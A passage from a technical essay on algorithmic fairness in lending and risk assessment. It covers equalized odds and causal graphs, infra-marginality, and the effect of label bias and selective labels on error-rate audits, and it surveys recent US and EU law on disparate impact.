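The most accurate score is A + X₂, which adds a point for Group 1 and deducts one for Group 2. The most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂. Once Y is known, X₂ carries no information about the group, so any use of A would make the score depend on the group given Y.

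In Scenario II, group membership affects wealth, X₃, and wealth alone affects repayment. The graph is A → X₃ → Y.

- Given A = a, X₃ comes from a normal distribution with mean a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), and otherwise from one with mean a − 1. Both have variance 1.
- P(Y = y | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2yx)).

Here the most accurate score is X₃, and the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds is X₃ − A.

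Let B be the best score and E the equalized-odds score in each scenario. The joint distribution of A, Y, B and E is the same in both scenarios.

1. A has the same distribution, since the groups are equally large.
2. B has the same distribution within each group. In Scenario I, B = A + Y + noise. For Group 1, this is normal around 2 with probability 88% and around 0 with probability 12%. For Group 2, it is normal around 0 with probability 12% and around −2 with probability 88%. Scenario II draws wealth from exactly these mixtures, and B is wealth.
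3. Y has the same distribution given A and B. In Scenario I, the odds of repayment before we see X₂ are e^(2a). Seeing X₂ = x multiplies them by the ratio of two normal densities, e^(−(x−1)²/2) ÷ e^(−(x+1)²/2) = e^(2x). The odds become e^(2(a+x)) = e^(2B), so the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2B)) in both groups. Scenario II uses this formula by definition.
4. The joint distribution of A, B and Y is the product P(A) × P(B | A) × P(Y | A, B), so it is the same too.
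5. In both scenarios E = B − A, so adding E changes nothing.

Hardt and colleagues say the probabilities in the third step are proportional to an expression that is actually the odds. The slip does not affect the result, and Kilbertus and colleagues give the exact formulas in their version of the proof.

If a lender approves everyone with a score above zero, an auditor finds these rates in either scenario (Group 1, then Group 2):

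| Score | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approval rate | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 97.7%, 50% | 50%, 2.3% | 92%, 8% | 92% |
| Equalized-odds score | 84.1%, 84.1% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 76%, 24% | 84% |

### The same verdict on opposite rules

The two scenarios differ in which score uses the group.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, which fails equalized odds | A + X₂, arrow from A | X₃, no arrow from A |
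| Equalized-odds score, which passes | X₂, no arrow from A | X₃ − A, arrow from A |

In Scenario I, equalized odds rules out the score that profiles people by group and permits the one that does not. In Scenario II, it does the reverse. A lender that looks only at wealth fails, and to pass, it must treat equally wealthy people differently by group. With a threshold of zero and a wealth of 0.5, an applicant from Group 2 scores 1.5 and gets the loan, while an applicant from Group 1 scores −0.5 and does not. Whether or not this shift by group is justified, the causal reading is wrong here, because the score that passes is the one with an arrow from group to score.

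Satisfying equalized odds also doesn't show that there is no directed path from A to the score. In Scenario I, which has the outcome-first graph, the score that satisfies equalized odds is at the end of such a path. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition, so satisfying it can't rule out a path either.

Combining several criteria does not help, because any test calculated from the score, the group and the outcome gives the same result in both scenarios. For example, the best score satisfies predictive parity at every score value in both scenarios. The equalized-odds score violates it in both, since people who score zero repay 88% of the time in Group 1 and 12% of the time in Group 2.

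Even seeing the features may not show whether a path exists. Suppose an auditor has columns for X₂ and X₃ and finds that X₃ = X₂ + A for every applicant. Perhaps X₃ is wealth and somebody calculated X₂ from it, or perhaps X₂ is a financial record and somebody calculated X₃ from it. Hardt and colleagues point out that the data fit both graphs. An auditor with access to the program could change A and run it again, but the result depends on which column stays fixed. A score equal to X₃ seems to ignore the group if we treat X₃ as an input, but not if an earlier step produced X₃ by adding A to X₂.

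Kilbertus and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about resolving variables, the features through which A may acceptably influence a decision. Even if everyone agrees on which features these are, no criterion based on the observed distribution can determine in general whether other directed paths lead from A to a predictor. This holds for the most accurate predictor and for the most accurate one that satisfies equalized odds.

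### How a rule cancels the influence of the group

In Scenario II, average wealth among repayers is 2 in Group 1 and 0 in Group 2. Among defaulters, it is 0 in Group 1 and −2 in Group 2. The gap is two points in both cases and wealth is equally spread around each average, so subtracting A removes the gap exactly. The direct arrow from A to the score offsets the path through wealth.

Baer and colleagues show how to achieve the same cancellation when credit ratings also differ in their spread. In their model, Y is a continuous outcome, which we can take to be the amount repaid. It equals β times the credit rating plus normal noise with variance σ². Ratings in group a are normal with mean μ and variance τ², both of which depend on the group. Let ρ be the share of the group's variance in repayment that the rating explains:

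ρ = β²τ² ÷ (β²τ² + σ²)

Among members of a group who repay the amount Y, the rating is normally distributed with mean (1 − ρ)μ + ρY/β and variance ρσ²/β². (The paper omits the division by β² in the variance.) Since μ and ρ differ between groups, the rating depends on the group even when Y is known. The rule removes this dependence in three steps.

1. Subtract (1 − ρ)μ from the rating.
2. Multiply the result by β/ρ. Its mean is now Y, and its variance is σ²/ρ.
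3. Add random noise with variance (c − 1/ρ)σ², where c is the largest value of 1/ρ in any group.

The score is now normal with mean Y and variance cσ² in every group, so it is independent of A given Y. The second step gives the stated variance only if we first divide by β², so the final rule is correct despite the misprint.

Here is an invented example with β = 2 and σ² = 4:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
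|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of ratings | 5 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| Share of variance explained, ρ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score | 2.5 × (rating − 1) + noise with variance 3 | 4 × (rating − 2) |

The best prediction for an applicant with a rating of 5 is 10, whatever their group, but the rule gives an average of 10 in Group 1 and exactly 12 in Group 2. For a rating of 3, the best prediction is 6, and the rule gives an average of 5 in Group 1 and exactly 4 in Group 2. The rule therefore favours Group 2 at the higher rating and Group 1 at the lower one. Group 1's ratings predict repayment better, so the rule has to add noise to its scores to make them as imprecise as Group 2's. Baer and colleagues find this step especially suspicious.

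This rule depends on group membership through the shift, the scale and the noise, but an auditor who compares people with equal repayments does not detect that dependence.

### Is cancellation too rare to matter?

The proof that equalized odds reduces to independence assumed faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. Defenders of the assumption argue that exact cancellation is very unlikely. If the score in Scenario II were X₃ − kA instead of X₃ − A, the gap between the groups' average scores among repayers would be 2 − 2k, which is zero only when k = 1. A lender that chose k for unrelated reasons would almost certainly not choose exactly 1.

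Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, prove a very general version of this claim. Among all the distributions that a causal graph allows, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. "Open" means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and "dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful. Earlier work had shown that, for linear models with normal noise and for discrete variables, randomly drawn parameters give an unfaithful distribution with probability zero. Boeken and colleagues extend this result to a broader class of models.

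The theorem is good support for assuming faithfulness in data that arose without anyone aiming at an independence. But a lender that tunes its classifier to satisfy equalized odds chooses k to close the gap, which gives k = 1, rather than drawing k at random. Even if we drew the average ratings, their spreads and β at random in the model of Baer and colleagues, the effects would cancel with probability one as long as the lender recalculated its rule for each draw.

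This does not contradict the theorem, because Boeken and colleagues require a restricted class of models to have at least one faithful member. The class of informative scores tuned to equalized odds has none if the outcome comes last and the groups repay at different rates. Their example of cancellation also involves a device built to produce it. When someone opens a window, a thermostat turns up the heating, which offsets the cold air, so the window has no net effect on the room's temperature.

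Kilbertus and colleagues likewise call such violations of faithfulness "by no means pathological" for predictors that people design. Neither scenario's graph is faithful to the data. The two graphs imply different independences, so they could not produce the same data if both were faithful. In Scenario I, repayment is independent of the group given the best score, even though an arrow runs from the group to repayment. This independence holds because the score contains all the information about repayment that the group provides, not because anyone tuned the score for fairness. Training for accuracy alone can therefore also break faithfulness.

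Near-cancellation is also a problem, and it isn't rare. Boeken and colleagues note that, in linear models with normal noise, parameters that produce only very weak dependences have positive probability. With k = 0.95 and a threshold of zero, the true positive rates in Scenario II are 85.3% and 82.9%. An auditor with 500 repayers from each group would usually find no significant difference, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points.

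In lending, satisfying equalized odds can even be evidence for a causal arrow from group to score. When base rates differ between groups, an informative but imperfect score is very unlikely to satisfy equalized odds exactly unless someone has adjusted the score using the group or a proxy for it.

Data from a later period can help distinguish the cases. Suppose Group 2's average rating in the last example rises from 4 to 5, with the same spread, and the lender keeps its old rule. Members of Group 2 then score two points higher on average than members of Group 1 who repay the same amount, so the lender no longer passes. But in Scenario I, X₂ remains independent of the group given repayment, however much the base rates change. Passing repeatedly as populations change is therefore better evidence than passing once, unless the lender retunes its rule before each audit.

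### What an independence test can reject

Unequal error rates are more informative about causes than equal ones. They show that some path between A and D is open given Y, even without the faithfulness assumption, but not which path. In Scenario II, for example, the score based on wealth alone has unequal error rates even though no arrow leaves A.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* examines the same asymmetry in a real dispute about sex discrimination. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel and colleagues found in 1975 that the difference largely disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. They concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated.

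The 2025 re-analysis distinguishes four hypotheses that one might mean by "no discrimination", where A is sex, X is the department and D is the admission decision:

- *Graphical*: there is no arrow from A to D.
- *Counterfactual*: no applicant's decision would change if we changed their sex and kept their department fixed.
- *Interventional*: if we set both sex and department, the chance of admission depends only on the department.
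- *Observational*: D is independent of A given X.

If no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables, the graphical and counterfactual hypotheses are equivalent. They imply the interventional hypothesis, which implies the observational one. Yet all four allow the same distributions of observed data, so the only available test is for independence within departments. Rejecting independence rejects all four hypotheses, but failing to reject it leaves the three causal ones undecided.

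The re-analysis gives an example much like the earlier one, in which a lender approved Group 1 on heads and Group 2 on tails. Every applicant has a 50% chance of admission, so the test detects no difference between the sexes, even though changing an applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

The test also works only if no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis on this ground, using an applicant's state of residence as an example. Technical skill could be another such factor. Department is then a collider, affected by both sex and the hidden factor, so comparing applicants within a department can create a dependence between sex and admission even when there is no arrow from one to the other, or hide a real effect.

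Some data could still count against the no-arrow hypothesis. If sex does not affect admission directly, each applicant either would or would not get into department x if they applied there. Men whom x admitted belong to the first type and women whom x rejected belong to the second. If sex is unrelated to the hidden factors, the two types are equally common among men and women, so for every department

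P(X = x, D = 1 | man) + P(X = x, D = 0 | woman) ≤ 1

The same holds with men and women exchanged. These are the instrumental-variable inequalities, which Pearl published in 1995. The re-analysis proves that they are the strictest possible test in this setting, because for any data that satisfy them, there is a model without an arrow that can generate those data. They are also the test for the counterfactual and interventional hypotheses when a hidden factor is allowed.

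These inequalities are extremely lenient. Suppose a university admits every man and rejects every woman, and applicants of each sex spread evenly over six departments. Each sum is then at most 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, far below the limit. Even then, the data alone do not rule out an absurd model with no arrow from sex to admission, in which a hidden factor leads men to choose departments that will admit them and women to choose departments that will reject them.

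For Berkeley's six largest departments, every estimated sum was below 0.4. The re-analysis also drew a million sets of probabilities compatible with the data, and none violated the inequalities. It concludes that these data cannot determine whether the admissions were fair.

The re-analysis applies the same tests to 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, where 6.6% of men and 3.7% of women graduated cum laude. A gap remains within academic fields, so if no hidden factor affects both field and distinction, the independence test rejects all four hypotheses, and the awards were unfair. If such a factor may exist, the data satisfy the inequalities and the verdict is again "undecidable".

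## Whether a decision may use the sensitive attribute to equalise error rates

The standard way to equalise true positive rates is to give each group its own score threshold, but separate thresholds violate the no-arrow criterion. The dispute is over whether people with the same score or people who would repay should be treated equally.

### Infra-marginality

Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each and the lender's scores are accurate, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 in either group would repay. A repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs one, so lending is profitable when the score is above 0.5.

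| Score | Group 1 applicants | Would repay | Group 2 applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 100 | 46 |

With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 57 of the 63 repayers in Group 1 (90.5%) and 36 of the 46 in Group 2 (78.3%). The lender treats applicants with the same score the same way, but the approval rates for repayers differ by 12 points, which violates equal opportunity. The gap arises because a larger share of Group 2's repayers have a score of 0.2.

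Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality, a term from economics. Whether a lender holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cutoff. The true positive rate averages over all repayers, including those with a score of 0.9, whose approval was never in doubt. A low rate in one group can therefore mean that the group faces a stricter cutoff, or only that fewer of its members have high scores.

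To close the gap without changing any decisions in Group 1, the lender needs to approve 5.6 more of Group 2's repayers. The only repayers it hasn't already approved in that group have a score of 0.2, so it must accept 28 Group 2 applicants with that score, or about 56% of them. More than 22 of those 28 would default, and the lender would still turn down all 30 people in Group 1 with the same score. Its profit would fall from 66 units to 49.

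A lender that cared only about profit would instead close the gap by rejecting about 64% of Group 1's applicants with a score of 0.6, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 78.3% and costs only 2.6 units. Nobody in Group 2 benefits. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that such group-specific thresholds are the best way to equalise false positive rates, even if the rates only need to be approximately equal. By contrast, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) treats any difference from the decisions of a single fixed cutoff as a departure from fairness. In this example, the earlier repair changes 28 decisions and this one changes about 13.

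The conflict extends beyond these numbers. In an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, no utility-maximising policy has equal false positive rates across groups. If we code default and denial as 1, equal false positive rates amount to equal opportunity. The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously, which excludes the perfect classifier.

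### Using the group to estimate risk

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the harm of separate thresholds with diabetes screening, where the patient bears the burden of a needless test and gets the benefit of early treatment. They assume screening is worthwhile when the risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%. In survey data on about 15,000 US adults, this threshold would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among those without diabetes, the rates are 79% and 67%. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would bring both overall screening rates to 75%, but some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and some white patients would have a test that is not worthwhile for them.

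This argument is weaker for loans. An applicant with a 20% chance of repaying may still want the loan, and the lender bears much of the loss. Separate thresholds can therefore benefit some members of Group 2 at the lender's expense, although borrowers who default may also be worse off.

The diabetes example also counts against the no-arrow criterion. At the same age and body mass index, Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients. A model without race therefore underestimates Asian patients' risk. At its threshold of 1.5% predicted risk, the actual risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. The model has to use race to apply the same risk threshold to everyone.

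A decision can thus use the group in two places, in estimating risk and in setting the threshold. If the group helps to predict the outcome, each of three common rules typically satisfies a different criterion:

| Rule | No arrow from group to decision | Same risk, same decision | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that ignores the group, one threshold | holds | fails | usually fails |
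| Score that uses the group, one threshold | fails | holds | usually fails |
| Score that uses the group, thresholds by group | fails | fails | holds |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues favour the second rule as a starting point, but they acknowledge reasons to ignore the group. Race-specific medical scores may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and gender-specific scores in court may reduce trust. Leaving the group out also sometimes reduces accuracy less than one might expect.

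### Who should bear the cost of weak prediction

Group 2's ten repayers with a score of 0.2 lose out because the lender cannot distinguish them from the 40 defaulters with the same score. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates shifts this burden to the lender, which is able to improve its predictions.

The argument is most persuasive when the score is crude. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that judges applicants only by their postcode, much as in redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose our two groups live in different neighbourhoods, so that everyone in Group 1 has a score of 0.63 and everyone in Group 2 has a score of 0.46. These scores are accurate on average, but with a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, the bank approves all of Group 1 and none of Group 2. Using the same cutoff for both groups is a poor defence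 if the bank has ignored information that would identify Group 2's repayers, and the true positive rates of 100% and 0% are a good reason to investigate.

True positive rates can also differ when predictions are equally accurate for both groups. In the features-first graph, the credit rating predicted repayment correctly for 80% of each group, but the true positive rates were unequal because fewer people in Group 2 had good ratings.

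Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the COMPAS data from Broward County. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a single detention threshold, set at a 25% risk of such an arrest, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. But the risk score separated defendants who were rearrested from those who were not about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not in 76% of comparisons among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants.

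When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores for Black defendants less informative, by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people, the false positive rate fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than guessing. The best way to equalise the rates without discarding information was to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper attaches these two numbers to the wrong groups, as its discussion shows.) If 25% is the right threshold, 17% is too strict and 31% is too lenient, and the victims of the people wrongly released would often come from those people's own community.

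So an error-rate gap is not a reliable measure of how well a score predicts. The incentive argument can still hold, because it concerns which improvements are worth paying for. In the lending example, suppose the lender could buy one of two pieces of information about Group 2. The first would separate the 50 people with a score of 0.2 into 10 with a 60% chance of repaying and 40 with a 10% chance. The second would separate the 30 people with a score of 0.6 into 12 with a 90% chance and 18 with a 40% chance.

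| Information | Group 2's true positive rate with one cutoff | Extra profit with one cutoff | Extra profit under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About people with a score of 0.2 | 91.3% | 2.0 units | 4.4 units |
| About people with a score of 0.6 | 62.6% | 3.6 units | 0.1 units |

Both pieces of information improve prediction. The first finds overlooked repayers, while the second widens the gap by exposing poor risks among people the lender used to approve. A lender with one cutoff would pay more for the second, but a lender that adjusts its thresholds in the cheapest way to meet equal opportunity would pay far more for the first. In this example, the criterion creates the incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe, even though Group 2's risk distribution accounts for much of the gap. The criterion is less useful when no such information exists, because the lender can then meet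 it only by rejecting good applicants in one group or accepting bad risks in the other.

### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

When places are limited, decision-makers may disagree about how much weight to give to diversity. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask whether causal fairness criteria can settle such disagreements. They prove that policies satisfying several of these criteria are almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is another policy, with no more places, that every decision-maker would prefer.

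The result covers three kinds of criteria:

- Counterfactual equalized odds compares applicants by how they would do if admitted. Those who would graduate must have the same chance of admission in every group, and so must those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness compares applicants who would have the same outcomes both if admitted and if rejected, and who share certain features.
- Path-specific fairness includes counterfactual fairness, as the case in which no causal path is allowed.

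The main conditions are these:

1. The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and they rank applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
2. Each group can contain applicants worth admitting.
3. The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no large block of applicants is tied.
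4. For the second and third criteria, the features used to compare applicants take finitely many values, and the groups overlap on them.

"Almost always" means the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the joint distribution of features and potential outcomes at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities.

The proof relies on counting equations. Under the first condition, any policy that is not dominated must admit the best applicants within each group, so it uses one threshold per group. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates together determine both thresholds. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal admission rates among those who would not graduate, and for almost every distribution the two thresholds do not meet this requirement.

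The theorem does not apply to equal opportunity, because equal opportunity imposes only one equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point for equal false positive rates and say that a policy satisfying them can sometimes be undominated. They also extend the negative result to ordinary equalized odds, which gives equal opportunity an important advantage over that stricter criterion.

Counterfactual fairness fares worst. In a simulation with 100,000 college applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that it required a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. This happens when test scores depend on race and any applicant might have had any other score as a member of the other group. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must then have the same chance as all their possible counterparts, so everyone's chance must be equal.

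If we treat the scores in our lending example as chances of graduating, we can see how many graduates the university loses by using such a lottery. With 100 places for the 200 applicants, a lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and 54 or 55 of the 100 graduate. If the university instead admits the 49 highest-scoring applicants from Group 1 and the 51 highest-scoring from Group 2, about 80 graduate, and Group 2 gets about one more place than under the lottery. Anyone who wants more graduates and more students from Group 2 would therefore prefer the second policy.

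The lottery can be avoided if being in one group rather than the other changes every applicant's score by the same number of points, because thresholds that differ by that number are then counterfactually fair. The affirmative action predictor of Wang and colleagues relies on this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider it unrealistic, since race is likely to affect different people's scores differently.

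Every decision-maker in the model prefers the better policy to the lottery, but some applicants who win a place in the lottery would lose it under that policy. The theorem also does not apply to someone who values a fair procedure for its own sake, because the decision-makers in the model care only about who is admitted. It does not support a common cutoff either, because a committee that values diversity will usually choose different thresholds for different groups, which the no-arrow criterion forbids.

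### United States law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. *Disparate impact* is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if the rule never mentions the trait and nobody intended the effect. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that a company's high school diploma requirement for promotion had an illegal disparate impact, because it excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance.

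The no-arrow criterion resembles the ban on disparate treatment, and setting different thresholds by race is close to a textbook violation of that ban. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause also restricts public bodies. In 2023, the Supreme Court barred universities from explicitly considering race in admissions, which rules out the race-specific thresholds that a committee might choose in the model of Nilforoshan and colleagues. An accurate score that uses race faces a similar objection.

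Courts and legislatures have been more tolerant of decisions that use sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a given COMPAS score reoffend less often than men with the same score, and that Wisconsin uses gender-specific risk scores for this reason. The state's Supreme Court accepted them in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because they improve accuracy, but it did not rule on equal protection. Some states let car insurers use gender to set prices, while others forbid it.

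Disparate-impact liability gave lenders and employers a reason to reduce gaps between groups, though error-rate gaps were never illegal in themselves and a business could defend a justified rule. On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) quotes the order's aim of eliminating this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree" possible. Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI* reports that the order told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to reconsider ongoing cases. "Equality of opportunity" in the order's title is therefore closer to the no-arrow criterion than to equal true positive rates.

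Three agencies have since changed their regulations:

- The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The change took effect on December 10, 2025. The department cited statutory and constitutional concerns about rules that go beyond intentional discrimination.
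- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on April 22, 2026, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau's page for *12 CFR Part 1002* states that it removed the "effects test" and that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.
- The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a Title VI rule on June 11, 2026, that matches the Justice Department's.

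None of these changes permits group-specific thresholds. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) notes that disparate treatment remains unlawful under Title VI. The credit rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders serve groups who might otherwise not get credit. Lenders may no longer define these groups by race, colour, national origin or sex, so they cannot use such a programme to give a racial group a lower threshold.

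Under the bureau's position, a lender with one cutoff and true positive rates of 90.5% and 78.3% no longer faces the threat of a federal disparate-impact claim under the credit act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is uncertain whether courts will agree. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and disparate-impact claims also have a basis in federal employment and housing law and in the laws of states such as Illinois and California.

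Organisations may still have reason to measure the gaps. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes a tension between the Title VI rule and the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A lender that finds a gap can look for better features without setting different thresholds by race.

### European Union law

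In the European Union, obtaining the data is often the first obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

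The provider may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass it to others, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period has ended.

These conditions suit an audit or a correction made during training better than they suit group-specific thresholds. A lender with separate thresholds needs to know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses the system, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after the correction.

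A lender with permission to process ethnicity data may still be barred from using it to treat applicants differently. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, including in access to services. It allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to origin, so a lender would probably need a basis in national law to use ethnicity-specific thresholds, as well as an exception that lets it process the data.

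## Whether the recorded outcome is the true one

An auditor needs to know each person's true outcome because equal opportunity compares groups only among people with Y = 1. Datasets often don't contain that outcome. Group membership may affect what is recorded, the outcome may be missing for everyone who was turned down, or an earlier decision may have changed it. Any of these problems can make true positive rates appear to differ between groups when they don't, or hide a real difference.

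### When group membership affects the record

Police data record arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, that group will look more criminal in the data, whatever its actual crime rate. Bank records similarly understate how many loans immigrant communities have repaid, because these communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) cites a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than others assigned the same risk level. Researchers call this kind of error label bias.

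Suppose a risk tool rates 100 people in each of two groups, and nobody acts on the ratings. Y = 1 means a person does not reoffend, and D = 1 means the tool rates them low-risk. Half of each group reoffends, and the tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The police arrest every reoffender in Group 2. They patrol Group 1's neighbourhoods less and miss 30% of its reoffenders, so the records list 15 of Group 1's 50 reoffenders as Y = 1.

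| Share rated low risk | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| People who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| People with no recorded arrest | 43 of 65 (66%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| People with a recorded arrest | 7 of 35 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Only three of the 15 misrecorded people have low-risk ratings, so they pull Group 1's measured true positive rate down to 66%. In general, if the base rate is p and the records list a share m of the people with Y = 0 as positive, the measured rate is

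[p × TPR + (1 − p) × m × FPR] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × m]

The graph is A → recorded outcome ← Y ← X → D, the measurement-error case that Anthis and Veitch match with demographic parity. Demographic parity does not use the recorded outcome, so the tool passes with 50% in each group, regardless of how the police behave. A model *trained* on these records could still underestimate Group 1's risk.

The measured gap suggests that the tool is too hard on Group 1, the group that the police watch less. Suppose a developer closes the gap by re-rating a random 41% of Group 1's high-risk people as low risk. The tool then satisfies equal opportunity on the records, with a measured true positive rate of 80% in both groups. But the actual true positive rates, which were both 80% before the change, are now 88% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2.

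Errors in the other direction do less damage. If the police wrongly arrested a random 30% of the people in Group 2 who do not reoffend, 35 people in the group would still be recorded as Y = 1, and 28 of them, still 80%, would have low-risk ratings. The measured false positive rate would rise from 20% to 34%, so equalized odds would fail, but equal opportunity would still hold. Random errors that remove people from Y = 1 therefore don't affect equal opportunity, but errors that wrongly add people can.

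### When only accepted people have outcomes

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, a problem researchers call selective labels. The lender in the opening example would see 48 repayers and 8 defaulters in Group 1, and 24 repayers and 7 defaulters in Group 2. It approved everyone whose outcome it knows, so the true positive rate in its data is 100% in both groups. The actual rate could be from 52% to 100% in Group 1 and from 26% to 100% in Group 2, depending on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender can still calculate the share of approved applicants who repay, because that doesn't involve the rejected ones.

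A lender that tests a *new* rule on past loans gets less trivial true positive rates, but they can be wrong. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom have a steady income. In each group, 40 of the people with a steady income would repay, and so would 10 of those without. The new rule approves everyone with a steady income, so its true positive rate is 40/50 = 80% in both groups. The previous lender approved everyone in Group 1 but turned away a random half of the people in Group 2 without a steady income. The data therefore include only 45 of Group 2's 50 repayers, and the measured rate for that group is 40/45 = 89%.

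In the graph A → past approval ← X → D, selecting on past approval opens a path between A and D through X. This is another case of selection on predictors, so conditioning on Y does not close the path.

The new rule seems to favour Group 2, even though the previous lender treated that group worse. If the new lender equalised the measured rates by rejecting one in ten of Group 2's steady earners, the true positive rate among all of that group's repayers would fall to 36/50 = 72%. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar finding by Kallus and Zhou, that fairness corrections do not achieve parity when earlier decisions have screened people out of the training data.

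Analysts can try to fill in the missing outcomes. If rejected and accepted people with the same features would repay at the same rate, a model fitted to the accepted can predict whether the rejected would have repaid. But Mitchell and colleagues note that lenders may never have accepted some kinds of applicants, so the model has to extrapolate to them. Assuming instead that all such applicants would have defaulted is convenient but unlikely to be correct.

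### When the decision changes the outcome

Even complete records can mislead if an earlier decision affected the outcome. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 40 would repay a loan at either a low or a high interest rate, 30 only at the low rate, and 30 at neither. A bank gives everyone a small first loan, at the low rate in Group 1 and the high rate in Group 2. It records 70 repayers in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2.

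The bank then uses a tool to decide who gets a larger loan. In both groups, the tool approves 36 of the 40 who would repay at either rate, 15 of the 30 who need a low rate, and 3 of the 30 who would default regardless. Its measured true positive rate is 51/70 = 73% in Group 1 and 36/40 = 90% in Group 2. The tool again seems to favour the group that got the worse deal, because the high rate caused Group 2's less secure borrowers to default.

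Here the graph is A → interest rate → Y ← X → D, with Y as the collider. The gap disappears if we define the outcome as repayment *at the low rate*. Each group then has 70 people with Y = 1, and the tool approves 51 of them.

### Equalized odds for a fixed decision

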